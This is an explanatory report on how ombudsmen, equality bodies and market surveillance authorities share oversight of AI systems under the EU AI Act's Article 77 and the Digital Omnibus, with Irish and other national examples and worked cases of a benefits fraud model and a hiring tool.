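# Technical capacity gaps when many small regulators share oversight of AI systems

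## Which bodies oversee AI, and what an audit is

Many countries have no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) and instead divide its oversight among existing bodies, such as ombudsmen, equality bodies, data protection authorities and sector regulators. Most of these bodies employ lawyers and caseworkers but few or no specialists in machine learning, the techniques by which computers derive rules from past data. Whether they can meaningfully audit an AI system, or only the correspondence about it, depends partly on the law and partly on what counts as an audit.

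Suppose a woman applies for an income benefit. The agency uses a model to estimate the fraud risk of every application, and hers gets a high score. A caseworker sees the score and refuses the claim. She complains to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies. The ombudsman's office has lawyers and caseworkers but no data scientist. Its staff can obtain the refusal letter and case notes and judge whether the agency gave proper reasons. But if the problem is that the model scores people like her too high, they won't find evidence of it in her file.

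Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Staff then review the highest-scoring requests and approve or decline them, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* In Australia, an algorithm sorts older people into funding classes for home support, and in most cases the human assessor cannot override the class. After hundreds of complaints, the federal ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaints but not the algorithm, as HelloCare reported in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Critics likened this to marking wrong answers without checking the formula behind them. The ombudsman oversees government administration, though, and such an inquiry can still find fault with how the agency explains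 its decisions or how long it takes to review them.

### Who can do what

The claimant could take her case to several bodies, and each would look at a different part of it.

An ombudsman investigates whether a government agency treated people fairly and followed the law. Ombudsmen can make recommendations but usually cannot fine an agency or overturn its decision. They still have influence, because many can open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint and agencies often comply. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes an investigation that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman opened on its own initiative into whether two agencies acted lawfully when their automated processes cancelled job seekers' income support. Both agencies accepted the recommendations, according to the office's announcement, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

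An equality body would ask whether the refusal was discriminatory, meaning that the claimant fared worse because of her sex, ethnic origin, disability or another protected characteristic. EU law requires every member state to have such a body. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) and a sister directive set these bodies' minimum powers, and member states had to write both directives into national law by June 2026. Equality bodies must be able to assist victims, open inquiries, issue findings and go to court. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, a handbook for the Council of Europe, explain that the power to go to court can take any of three forms: suing on behalf of victims, joining a case in their support, or suing in the body's own name in the public interest. National law determines whether the findings are binding.

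A national human rights institution has a wider remit and usually weaker powers. It advises government, monitors and reports on human rights as a whole under UN standards called the Paris Principles, and in some countries also hears complaints. It would be more likely to ask whether the scoring scheme should exist in that form than to reopen one woman's refusal. Countries often combine these roles in one body. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is also the Dutch equality body, and France's Defender of Rights is both ombudsman and equality body.

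A data protection authority examines whether the agency handled her personal data lawfully. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it can investigate, order changes and issue fines. It also enforces a rule close to her complaint. With some exceptions, the GDPR forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In the Schufa case of December 2023, about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "solely" to cover a score that plays a "determining role" in the final decision, so the rule may still apply even though a caseworker signed the refusal.

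The market surveillance authority comes from a different tradition, product safety. It checks goods against the rules for sale and use, and under the EU's AI Act of 2024 it checks AI systems in the same way. It can demand documents, run tests and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. A claimant may complain to it, but Shrishak and Pénicaud point out that the authority has no general duty to act on her complaint and that she would have no standing in the proceedings. They advise people in her position to go to a rights body, a public authority that supervises or enforces fundamental rights law. Ombudsmen, equality bodies, human rights institutions and data protection authorities can all qualify.

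National law varies a good deal, so the table gives only the usual position in the EU.

| Body | Recommend | Order | Fine | Go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Yes, its main tool | Rarely | No, as a rule | In some countries |
| Equality body | Yes | Where national law makes its decisions binding | In some countries | Yes, in at least one form |
| Human rights institution | Yes, its main tool | Rarely | No, as a rule | In some countries |
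| Data protection authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes, up to withdrawal or recall | Yes, under national penalty rules | Depends on national law |

The case for giving AI oversight to bodies like these, instead of founding a new regulator, is that they already know the sector, have the legal standing to act and receive the complaints. An unlawful refusal is also unlawful whether a clerk or a model caused it. Equinet, the network of 48 European equality bodies, makes this argument for its members in *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, citing their experience, their powers over private firms as well as public agencies, and a growing body of cases on insurance and banking algorithms, facial recognition and a dating application. Equinet has an interest in the outcome, and a list of cases does not show how closely anyone examined the inner workings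 of the systems.

When existing bodies oversee AI, each also handles only the part of a complaint within its remit. In *London Borough of Lambeth (25 011 119)*, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman dealt with a man's complaint about his housing benefit but left the part about his request for information to the Information Commissioner, the data protection authority. This split is an inconvenience in an ordinary case, but when a decision relies on a risk score, it can leave one body holding the evidence and another judging the outcome.

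### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the AI Act. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, which carry strict duties, include tools for sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating credit and deciding access to public benefits. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else, which is most AI now in use, faces no new rules. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Providers must manage risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, log the system's activity, design for human oversight and keep technical documentation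 that lets authorities judge compliance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, must oversee and monitor it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, defines these roles so that a benefits agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises.

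The claimant's risk score belongs in the high-risk group. One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a human. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even though a person makes the final decision.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for systems of this type from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An agency running a fraud model today may therefore have no duty under the Act to hold the technical file until August 2030. Equality law and the GDPR apply in the meantime.

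### Three depths of audit

An audit of an AI system is a structured check against a legal or technical standard, done by someone independent of the system's developers and users. Auditors can work at three depths.

In a document review, an auditor reads what the provider or the agency has written about the system. The auditor can learn what the system is for, which inputs it uses, what tests its builders ran and whether the legally required paperwork exists. The IMA (2026), the British authority that protects the rights EU citizens kept after Brexit, worked largely at this depth on DWP's advances model. It held discussions with the department, made a site visit and drew on the department's own fairness assessment, and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. However, a model that does not use nationality may still flag foreign nationals more often, because another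 input, such as a short address history, can act as a proxy for nationality.

In an outcome test, the auditor compares a system's results across groups or cases without examining how the system works. In an invented example, an agency scores 10,000 claims in a year, 2,000 of them from people born abroad. It flags 240 of those (12%) and 480 of the other 8,000 (6%), so foreign-born claimants face a fraud check twice as often. Caseworkers confirm fraud in 24 of the 240 and 96 of the 480. That is 1.2% of all claimants in each group, so the extra checks on the foreign-born have turned up no higher rate of fraud.

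A caseworker could do this arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The hard part is getting records that show both the flag and the group, and choosing the groups well. Shrishak and Pénicaud give the example of a system that works well for black people overall but badly for black women. The auditor cannot tell from the figures why the rates differ, and whether the agency can justify the difference is a legal question.

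Internal inspection, which means examining the data, code or model itself, is the way to find out why a system produces its results. A specialist might discover that postcode drives the score, or that the model learned from old investigations that focused on certain neighbourhoods. It is also the only kind of audit that can confirm that the system matches its paperwork. It needs expert staff and considerable cooperation from whoever holds the system.

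Which of the three reveals the most depends on what the body is investigating. Clean code can still produce unequal results, so a body concerned with discrimination may learn more from a year of outcomes than from the model's internals. If the complaint is that the agency never had a lawful basis for scoring anyone, the documents may be enough.

### Four meanings of capacity

People who say that a regulator "lacks capacity" to audit AI can mean at least four things, and the remedies differ.

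A body that protects fundamental rights can act only where national law gives it the power to. In an example from Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, an authority that protects consumers in one sector cannot take action in labour law. An ombudsman whose statute covers only individual complaints has the same difficulty with a model that affects everybody.

Auditors also need access to the system. An agency that bought its model may hold little more than the manual, while the supplier claims the rest as trade secrets. In February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a regulator or court, not the company, must weigh such secrets against a person's right to an explanation. Somebody also has to know that the system exists. When Sweden's Equality Ombudsman studied employers' use of AI in 2023, it found that some did not realise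 they were using it.

Regulators also need skilled staff. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated possible discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system and concluded that such cases ideally require training staff lawyers and hiring data scientists. Not every office needs its own data scientist, but someone there must know which questions to ask an outside expert.

The last is time and money, which can run short even where the law, the documents and the people are all in place. Unia, the Belgian equality body, has said that its complaints workload makes it hard to notice when several complaints concern the same organisation. Its intake form has a field for recording that an AI system was involved, but staff easily overlook it because it is so deep in the form.

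A body can have any one of these and lack the rest. An office may hold a complete technical file that none of its staff can interpret, or an ombudsman may employ a data scientist but have no right to the data. Article 77 of the AI Act lets rights bodies obtain documents and request tests through the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't provide staff or a budget.

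## How a rights body gets documents and tests under the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 77 of the EU AI Act had four paragraphs, and the European Commission's *Article 77* page still carries that wording. Paragraph 1 let rights bodies request and access any documentation created or maintained under the Act about the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A body had to need the documents for its mandate, stay within its jurisdiction and inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Paragraph 2 required each member state to publish a list of its rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Paragraph 3 dealt with testing, and paragraph 4 bound the bodies to the Act's confidentiality rules.

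Under this text, an ombudsman handling a complaint about a benefit claimant's fraud score could have asked for the logs of the system's activity and the technical documentation, which is the provider's file on the system's design, data, testing and limits.

Member states had to decide which bodies qualified. The Commission issued guidance in an interpretative note in October 2024, as reported in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors’ role under EU’s AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Under the note, a body qualified if national law let it enforce the law or check whether others obeyed it, for instance by demanding information. Purely advisory work was not enough, according to the summary in *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ* (Γυφτοκώστα, 2025), a study for the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis.

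In their legal commentary *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) pointed out that Article 77 left open whether bodies set up only under national law belonged on the lists. They predicted that countries would answer differently, which they did. Homo Digitalis (2025) counted 210 authorities named by 25 of the 27 member states by May 2025. Belgium, Germany and Spain each named more than twenty, while Greece named four. Γυφτοκώστα attributes this spread to how each state organises its government, not to how much it cares about rights. Data protection authorities appeared on the lists of 21 countries, ombudsmen on 18, equality bodies on 14 and human rights institutions on seven.

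Being on the list does not give a body a new mandate. Digital Austria describes Article 77 as a right, not an obligation, so a listed body may choose never to use it.

A rights body also has to know there is something to ask about. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that providers must report problems to market surveillance authorities but not to rights bodies, and they suspect that the new powers may stay hypothetical for that reason. Other articles of the Act partly fill the gap. A market surveillance authority must inform rights bodies when it learns of a serious incident with a high-risk system, and it must inform and cooperate with them when it finds a risk to fundamental rights. It must also consult them when a system complies with the Act but still endangers those rights. These duties apply only once the authority has noticed a problem. If a fraud model flags foreign-born claimants twice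 as often as others but nobody has compared the rates, the authority won't know to inform rights bodies.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, replaced paragraph 1 and added paragraphs 1a and 1b.

Paragraph 1 no longer mentions Annex III, so a rights body can now request any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act, whatever the system's level of risk. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had found the old limit regrettable because systems outside the high-risk category can also violate rights.

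The wider scope should help most when providers decide that their own tools are not high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude this about a tool used in a sensitive field if the tool's task is limited enough. The Commission had proposed to abolish the duty to register these tools in a public EU database. Parliament and Council kept the duty but shortened the entry, which no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the European Digital Rights network and groups including Amnesty International. A rights body that wants those reasons can now ask for the provider's internal assessment. Under the 2024 text, the provider could reply that Article 77 did not apply because the tool was not high-risk.

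In exchange, the route became longer. The 2024 text did not specify whom a rights body should ask. Now the request goes to the market surveillance authority. Under paragraph 1a that authority must grant access, and if it does not hold the material it must get it from the provider or the deployer "without undue delay". In the fraud-score case the ombudsman would write to the authority and explain why the office needs the file. The authority would check its own records, ask the benefits agency or its supplier for whatever was missing and pass it on under the confidentiality rules. (For some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office takes the authority's place.)

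Paragraph 1b requires the authority and the rights body to cooperate closely, exchange information and give each other the help they need to carry out their mandates. For example, an equality body can ask the authority to explain a system, and the authority can ask the equality body what discrimination law requires.

This process only works if a country has a market surveillance authority. Every member state had named its rights bodies by 17 June 2026, but only nine had designated both their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which oversee the organisations that certify AI systems. Six had not designated any competent authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. In those six countries, an ombudsman had a right of access but no office to send the request to.

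### Asking for a test

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* page compares the old and new wording and shows that paragraph 3 is unchanged. The rights body must first obtain the documentation. If that is not enough to establish whether someone has breached EU law protecting fundamental rights, the body may send the market surveillance authority a "reasoned request" to test the system by technical means. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and with the "close involvement" of the body that asked.

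This may be the most useful part of the article for an office without machine-learning staff, because the office only has to say what it wants to find out and technicians from elsewhere run the test. The Act has detailed rules on testing in real-world conditions, but paragraph 3 doesn't refer to them, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler take this to mean that a rights body may ask for any kind of test. On their reading, an ombudsman could request a comparison of flag rates by country of birth without requesting an examination of the model's code.

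Testing still covers only high-risk systems. If a provider has declared its CV-sorting tool exempt, an equality body can read the provider's reasons but cannot get the tool tested unless that classification is overturned. The amendment may also have accidentally widened testing. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler read the 2024 article as covering only Annex III systems, which left out AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment removed that limit from paragraph 1, and paragraph 3 refers simply to "the high-risk AI system". Read literally, the article now lets a rights body request tests of those products as well.

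### The gatekeeper dispute

In December 2025, while the Omnibus was still a proposal, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to the government department responsible for AI. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) raises an objection shared by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions. IHREC reads the 2024 text as allowing a rights body to approach a provider or deployer directly. If every request has to go through the market surveillance authority, that authority becomes a gatekeeper. It may refuse requests, or handle them slowly because they add to the work of an office already short of capacity. It may also filter what it passes on, which is harder to detect because a lawyer who receives 40 pages of a 200-page file may not realise the rest is missing. In IHREC's view, this damages the independence of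 bodies whose job includes investigating the state.

EDRi makes much the same complaint about the final text and worries most about systems that police and migration authorities use. Γυφτοκώστα, though, read the confidentiality rules of the 2024 Act as already forcing rights bodies to go through the market surveillance authority for such systems, so the change there is smaller than it looks. Disclosure could also require consulting the police or migration authority concerned beforehand.

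The legislators reply in recital 36 of the Omnibus that rights bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national law to request information directly from operators. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and have no binding force of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A binding sentence in the new paragraph 1 also leaves the bodies' powers and independence unchanged. The route through the authority therefore adds to what a body could already do, and EDRi accepts that this is better than a text that blocked direct requests.

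How much the reply is worth depends on what a body could do before. The four bodies that Greece listed cover most of the range:

| Greek body | Powers it already has | What Article 77 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Unannounced inspections, seizure of files, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Files on systems that process no personal data |
| Communications privacy authority | Inspections of telecoms providers, penalties | Files on AI systems within its field |
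| Ombudsman | Any document held by a public service, site visits, witnesses; recommendations only | Files held by private suppliers |
| National Commission for Human Rights | Requests to public and private bodies; no penalties | An authority that must fetch what others decline to send |

A data protection authority loses almost nothing, and sometimes it is both the rights body and the market surveillance authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) points out that for certain high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice, the Act reserves the market surveillance role for the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions.

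The national commission, by contrast, has no penalty to apply when a company refuses its request for documents, though Recital 36 preserves its right to ask. The Omnibus therefore removed a claim that such a body might not have been able to enforce anyway. Even IHREC, which argued for direct requests to operators under the old text, added the condition that they be consistent with the body's national powers. Nothing in the four original paragraphs penalised a company that ignored a request. In return, the weak body gets help from an authority that can compel an answer and is legally required to assist. Where that authority is competent and willing, the body is probably better off than before.

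A rights body without its own power to demand documents has nothing to fall back on if the market surveillance authority delays or refuses. Article 77 sets no deadline for the authority and no procedure for challenging a refusal. The legislators could have set a deadline, since the same regulation gives the AI Office four months to tell a market surveillance authority whether it will act on a request to look into a system. For rights bodies, the standard is only "without undue delay". A national parliament can fix this by giving its weaker bodies their own power to demand documents, and IHREC suggests protocols between authorities with maximum response times. Without either, the objection that the authority acts as a gatekeeper holds for the bodies that rely on Article 77 most.

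### The unfinished interpretative note

Guidance from the Commission could settle some of this. By late 2025 it had drafted a revision of its 2024 note, which a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, was due to discuss on 9 December. There is no sign of a final version. The Commission's page on the Board, which covers meetings up to 18 November 2026, lists six documents that the Board has endorsed, on matters such as medical devices and technical standards, and none concerns Article 77. The Board endorsed more subgroup papers in June 2026, which were due to appear shortly, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, which does not give their titles. Rights bodies still have only the 2024 note and the draft revision, both written before the relevant paragraph was amended.

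Paragraph 1 entitles a rights body to material in "accessible language", and IHREC's comments on the draft note show why an office of lawyers needs guidance on this. Equinet's *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023) had asked the legislators for information that equality bodies could use in practice, and the phrase partly meets that request. But the draft did not mention the phrase, and the Act does not specify whether the provider or the market surveillance authority has to turn an engineer's file into something a caseworker can follow. A provider could argue that a file in good German is accessible to a German ombudsman. IHREC wants the rights body to choose, and to be able to demand the raw material as well. The Omnibus helps with the raw material because it now requires a "machine-readable format", so a body with one capable analyst can load the figures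 into a spreadsheet instead of copying them from a scan.

The word "insufficient" decides whether a body can get a test. An office without specialists has trouble here, because to write a reasoned request it must explain what the file lacks. Suppose the provider reports that its fraud model is right in 91% of cases. A lawyer may take that as an answer. A statistician would ask for the error rate among foreign-born claimants, and the lack of that figure is the argument for a test. IHREC proposes to treat a file as insufficient when facts needed to judge a breach are missing, unclear or inconsistent, and its examples make a serviceable checklist:

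- where the data came from
- whether the data represent the people whom the system scores
- what monitoring has found since the system went into use
- how errors are distributed across protected groups

It would also count any inaccessible file as insufficient. If the Commission accepted that, a body's inability to understand a file would become a valid ground for a test, and its lack of technical staff would no longer be an obstacle at this step. A market surveillance authority might fairly object that it would then be testing systems whose documentation is good.

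The Commission's draft measured "reasonable time" by the urgency of the case, the complexity of the test and the capacity of the market surveillance authority. Under the last criterion, an understaffed authority may lawfully take longer, which delays the rights body while the system continues to score people. IHREC asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks, with the time allowed based on how severely the system could affect people.

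The draft offered rights bodies more on "close involvement". The authority would consult the rights body on the test plan beforehand, stay in touch with its named contact during the test, and share detailed outputs and conclusions. IHREC wants involvement at every stage, so that the method fits the legal question. Involvement probably matters most when the test is planned, because the equality body will learn nothing about discrimination if the authority checks only overall accuracy.

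### What a rights body can ask for now

Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, when market surveillance authorities also gained their powers, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. Most of the documents that Article 77 was written for do not exist yet, because the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the duty to keep technical documentation.

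| From | What applies | What a rights body can request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 77; enforcement of the bans and transparency duties | Material on banned practices and on duties such as disclosing a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems | Technical documentation, logs and tests, for new or significantly redesigned systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | The same for those products |
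| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same for agencies' older models |

Until December 2027, then, Article 77 is useful mainly for the bans and the transparency rules. Enforcement of both is now split three ways, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of the Commission's announcement: the AI Office covers the systems in its charge, the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those of EU institutions, and national authorities cover the rest. An equality body that suspects a city of social scoring can ask the authority for the material it holds and require the authority to seek more from the city, as long as that material was created or maintained under the Act. For an ordinary fraud model, there will usually be little such material. Some providers are preparing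 their files early, and a rights body loses nothing by asking for them, but a provider could reply that a voluntary draft falls outside the article.

Tests are even further off, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system is formally high-risk, so it is hard to see what a request under paragraph 3 could refer to.

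Some systems will stay exempt for much longer, because recital 39 extends the exemption for existing systems to every later copy of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change. If a company sells one copy of a CV-screening product to an employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product to others for years without a technical file under the Act. EDRi therefore expects providers to rush systems onto the market. The 2030 deadline does not apply to systems that only private employers or landlords use.

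In the meantime, rights bodies rely mostly on other laws. A data protection authority can use the GDPR to obtain any information it needs for its tasks. An ombudsman with powers like those of the Greek one can demand whatever the agency has on file, including the contract with the supplier and any tests the agency ran for its own purposes. A body without such powers can ask the agency to share the information voluntarily, or it can alert a data protection authority, which can then investigate.

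## How oversight is divided among authorities

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, a fundamental rights body goes to the market surveillance authority responsible for the AI system. That authority is harder to identify in a country with fourteen such authorities than in a country with one. The Act requires each member state to have at least one and lets the state decide how to organize oversight. A state can give most of the work to a central authority, or divide it among its existing regulators and add a coordinator.

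### One authority or many

The argument for dividing oversight among many authorities is that existing regulators already know their sectors. A medicines regulator that has inspected infusion pumps for twenty years knows which failures hurt patients, has inspectors with a right of entry, and already receives the manufacturers' files. An AI component is one more thing for it to check. A new agency would need years to learn the same things and would ask the same companies many of the same questions. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, reports that the Irish government chose the distributed design in March 2025 to use what existing regulators know.

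The case for a single authority is mostly about staffing. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and technical standards. A country with fourteen market surveillance authorities has to meet that requirement in each of them. If it can hire only ten engineers, a central agency can let one specialise in language models and another in fairness statistics, and the engineers can check each other's work. If the same ten are spread over fourteen offices, at least four offices have no engineer and most of the others have only one.

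A central authority also makes it clear who is responsible. People know where to send complaints, and parliament knows which agency to question. When many authorities share oversight, each can say in good faith that a case belongs to another. But a central agency may know a lot about AI and little about hiring or hospitals, and if the government underfunds it, supervision suffers in every sector at once.

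Member states cannot easily centralise oversight in full, because the AI Act itself assigns some fields. It reserves areas such as border control for data protection authorities or their equivalents, and it normally leaves the AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services to financial supervisors. Each state decides who oversees the rest, including hiring, education and welfare, where many complaints about discrimination arise.

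### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland named nine rights bodies in 2024. In March 2025 it named eight competent authorities, which apply the AI Act nationally, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and regulators for medicines, railways and communications. By mid-September 2025 there were fifteen competent authorities, and The Irish Times (2026) reported the same number in August 2026. Fourteen supervise AI systems, while the Minister for Transport only oversees certification bodies.

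Ireland's government published the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 on 19 June, and the President signed it into law on 21 July. Parliament passed it without amendment, and it takes effect on dates that the Minister for Enterprise sets, according to the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The law creates a coordinator, the AI Office of Ireland, and Paul Byrne is its first chief executive, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

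The AI Office of Ireland helps the authorities share information, investigate jointly and find expert advice, and it is the country's single point of contact for the EU. The minister can order it to follow government policy in some of its work but not in its coordination of the authorities, which limits political interference in their cases. The functions that Lynch and Davis list, however, do not include ordering an authority to take a case or settling a dispute between two authorities. If two regulators each think the other is responsible, the AI Office of Ireland can bring them together and try to persuade one to take the case.

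The procedure for imposing fines also differs by authority. For most authorities, an independent adjudicator decides on the fine and the High Court must confirm the decision. The Central Bank and the consumer regulator impose fines under their own statutes. Companies in different sectors that break the same article of the AI Act may therefore go through different procedures.

Section 59 of the Irish Act follows the 2024 wording of Article 77, which the Digital Omnibus replaced six days after the President signed the Act. The EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so Irish bodies should use the new route, but a company could still cite the Irish Act to justify withholding documents on a system outside Annex III.

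### Other countries, and the missed deadlines

Spain was the first member state to create a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA. It acts as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and supports start-ups and small firms. The AI Office of Ireland has a similar duty to promote innovation. Supervisors may find it awkward to be strict with firms they also help.

Germany has turned to the Federal Network Agency, which also oversees telecoms, energy, post and railways. This saves the cost of founding a new agency and draws on an office that already employs engineers, although it has no background in hiring or welfare. The Dutch design pairs two coordinators, the data protection authority, which is used to defending individuals, and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure, which is used to inspecting equipment. The two must agree on who leads in each case.

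Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Ten days before the deadline, 13 had not announced any and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national designs. It attributes the delays to disputes over powers, slow legislatures and politics. In France, ministries reportedly argued for months over which powers each authority should get. Luxembourg's parliament had received the law months earlier but was still examining it when the deadline passed. In Germany, an early election delayed the work.

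In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted only nine states that had designated both required kinds of authority, so most were at least ten months late. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier one, since a government can announce an authority long before any law gives it powers.

States published their lists of rights bodies sooner, though two had still not done so six months after the deadline. Naming an existing ombudsman is probably easier than deciding which ministry's regulator should take on a new field.

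Most of the fourteen national designs the study could examine assigned certification to a few bodies but divided market surveillance among several existing regulators. Some states gave their data protection authority a role in market surveillance, and others did not. Rights bodies in many countries will therefore have to deal with several supervisors.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer in Cork starts using new software that ranks job applicants. A Dublin firm built it on a general-purpose model licensed from another company. A 56-year-old woman with the right experience applies for six jobs, never gets an interview, and suspects that the software marks older people down.

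The Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), the state body for employment disputes and one of the fifteen authorities, would probably supervise the software. At first, the Dublin firm has the technical file, not any authority, and the retailer has the hiring records. The WRC can demand the file, and a provider that refuses commits a criminal offence punishable by up to six months in prison.

Article 77 gives the applicant no right to the file. IHREC, Ireland's equality body, can request it through the WRC and may later ask for a test. The WRC hears claims under Irish employment equality law, so it also decides whether the retailer discriminated. IHREC can help the applicant with her claim but cannot rule on it.

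The case can go wrong at each hand-off:

| Hand-off | Risk | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant to an authority | Duplication | She can complain to the WRC or the AI Office of Ireland about the software, and to the Data Protection Commission about her data |
| Authority to the right supervisor | Gap between mandates | If the employer is a bank, the Central Bank and the WRC may each expect the other to act |
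| IHREC to the WRC, for the file | Delay | Article 77 sets no fixed deadline |
| WRC to the provider | Delay | The provider argues that its software is not high-risk |
| IHREC to the WRC, for a test | Delay | The request needs an official form, and the Irish Act only obliges the WRC to consider it and reply; the duty to organise the test is in the EU text |
| Supervisor to the tribunal | Gap between mandates | Confidentiality rules may keep the file out of the hearing |

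The Irish Act forbids staff of a competent authority to disclose confidential information they obtain in that role, so it is unclear whether a WRC inspector could give the Dublin firm's file to the colleague who hears the discrimination claim. The WRC's tribunal cannot request the file under Article 77, because the WRC is not one of the nine rights bodies. IHREC can request it, but is also bound by the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The WRC could therefore hold the best evidence on the claim while its tribunal decides the case without it.

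The applicant has six months to bring her discrimination claim, or twelve if she has a good reason for the delay, and the file may not arrive by then. She would do better to file the claim first and look for technical evidence afterwards. She does not need to prove how the software works. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Comparing how often the software shortlists older and younger applicants could be enough, and the retailer's records may contain the figures.

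The WRC would also be in an odd position if its inspectors had earlier found no fault with the software. The tribunal could still rule for the applicant without contradicting them, because a system can comply with the AI Act and still discriminate, but a retailer would cite the clean inspection in its defence.

### Two similar tools, two supervisors

Now suppose that the retailer had bought a nearly identical product from the company that makes the underlying model. Its supervisor would be the AI Office in Brussels. Under Article 75, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. National authorities keep four kinds of system:

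- AI related to products covered by EU product law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or road traffic
- certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

Hiring is not on the list. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn has that status, so the AI Office would supervise a candidate-ranking feature built into LinkedIn, whoever made the model.

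The AI Office's exclusive role covers an organisation that uses these systems only if that organisation belongs to the provider's group. The Cork retailer does not, so Irish authorities still supervise it.

| | Dublin firm's tool | Model maker's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of the provider | WRC, probably | AI Office |
| Supervisor of the retailer | WRC, probably | WRC, probably |
| Where IHREC asks for the technical file | WRC | AI Office |
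| Who receives the provider's reports of serious incidents | WRC | AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's home country |
| Who can take the tool off the market | WRC | AI Office, after notifying the national authority |

There is a sensible argument for having the AI Office oversee these products, since it already oversees the models and it would be wasteful for 27 countries to investigate the same product. The legislators give coherence and clarity as their reasons. A small national authority might also be relieved not to face one of the largest technology companies alone.

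Problems arise when it is unclear which company is at fault. The software may rank older applicants low because of how the model was trained, or because the retailer told it to prefer recent graduates. To find out which, an investigator needs both the provider's file and the retailer's settings, but each supervisor has direct authority over only one of the companies. The law obliges the supervisors to cooperate. If the WRC suspects the provider, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office through the AI Office of Ireland, and the AI Office must reply within four months, with reasons if it decides not to act. IHREC has no such right to a reply. It can ask the AI Office for documents and can complain, but it must persuade the WRC to make the request if it wants the four-month deadline to apply.

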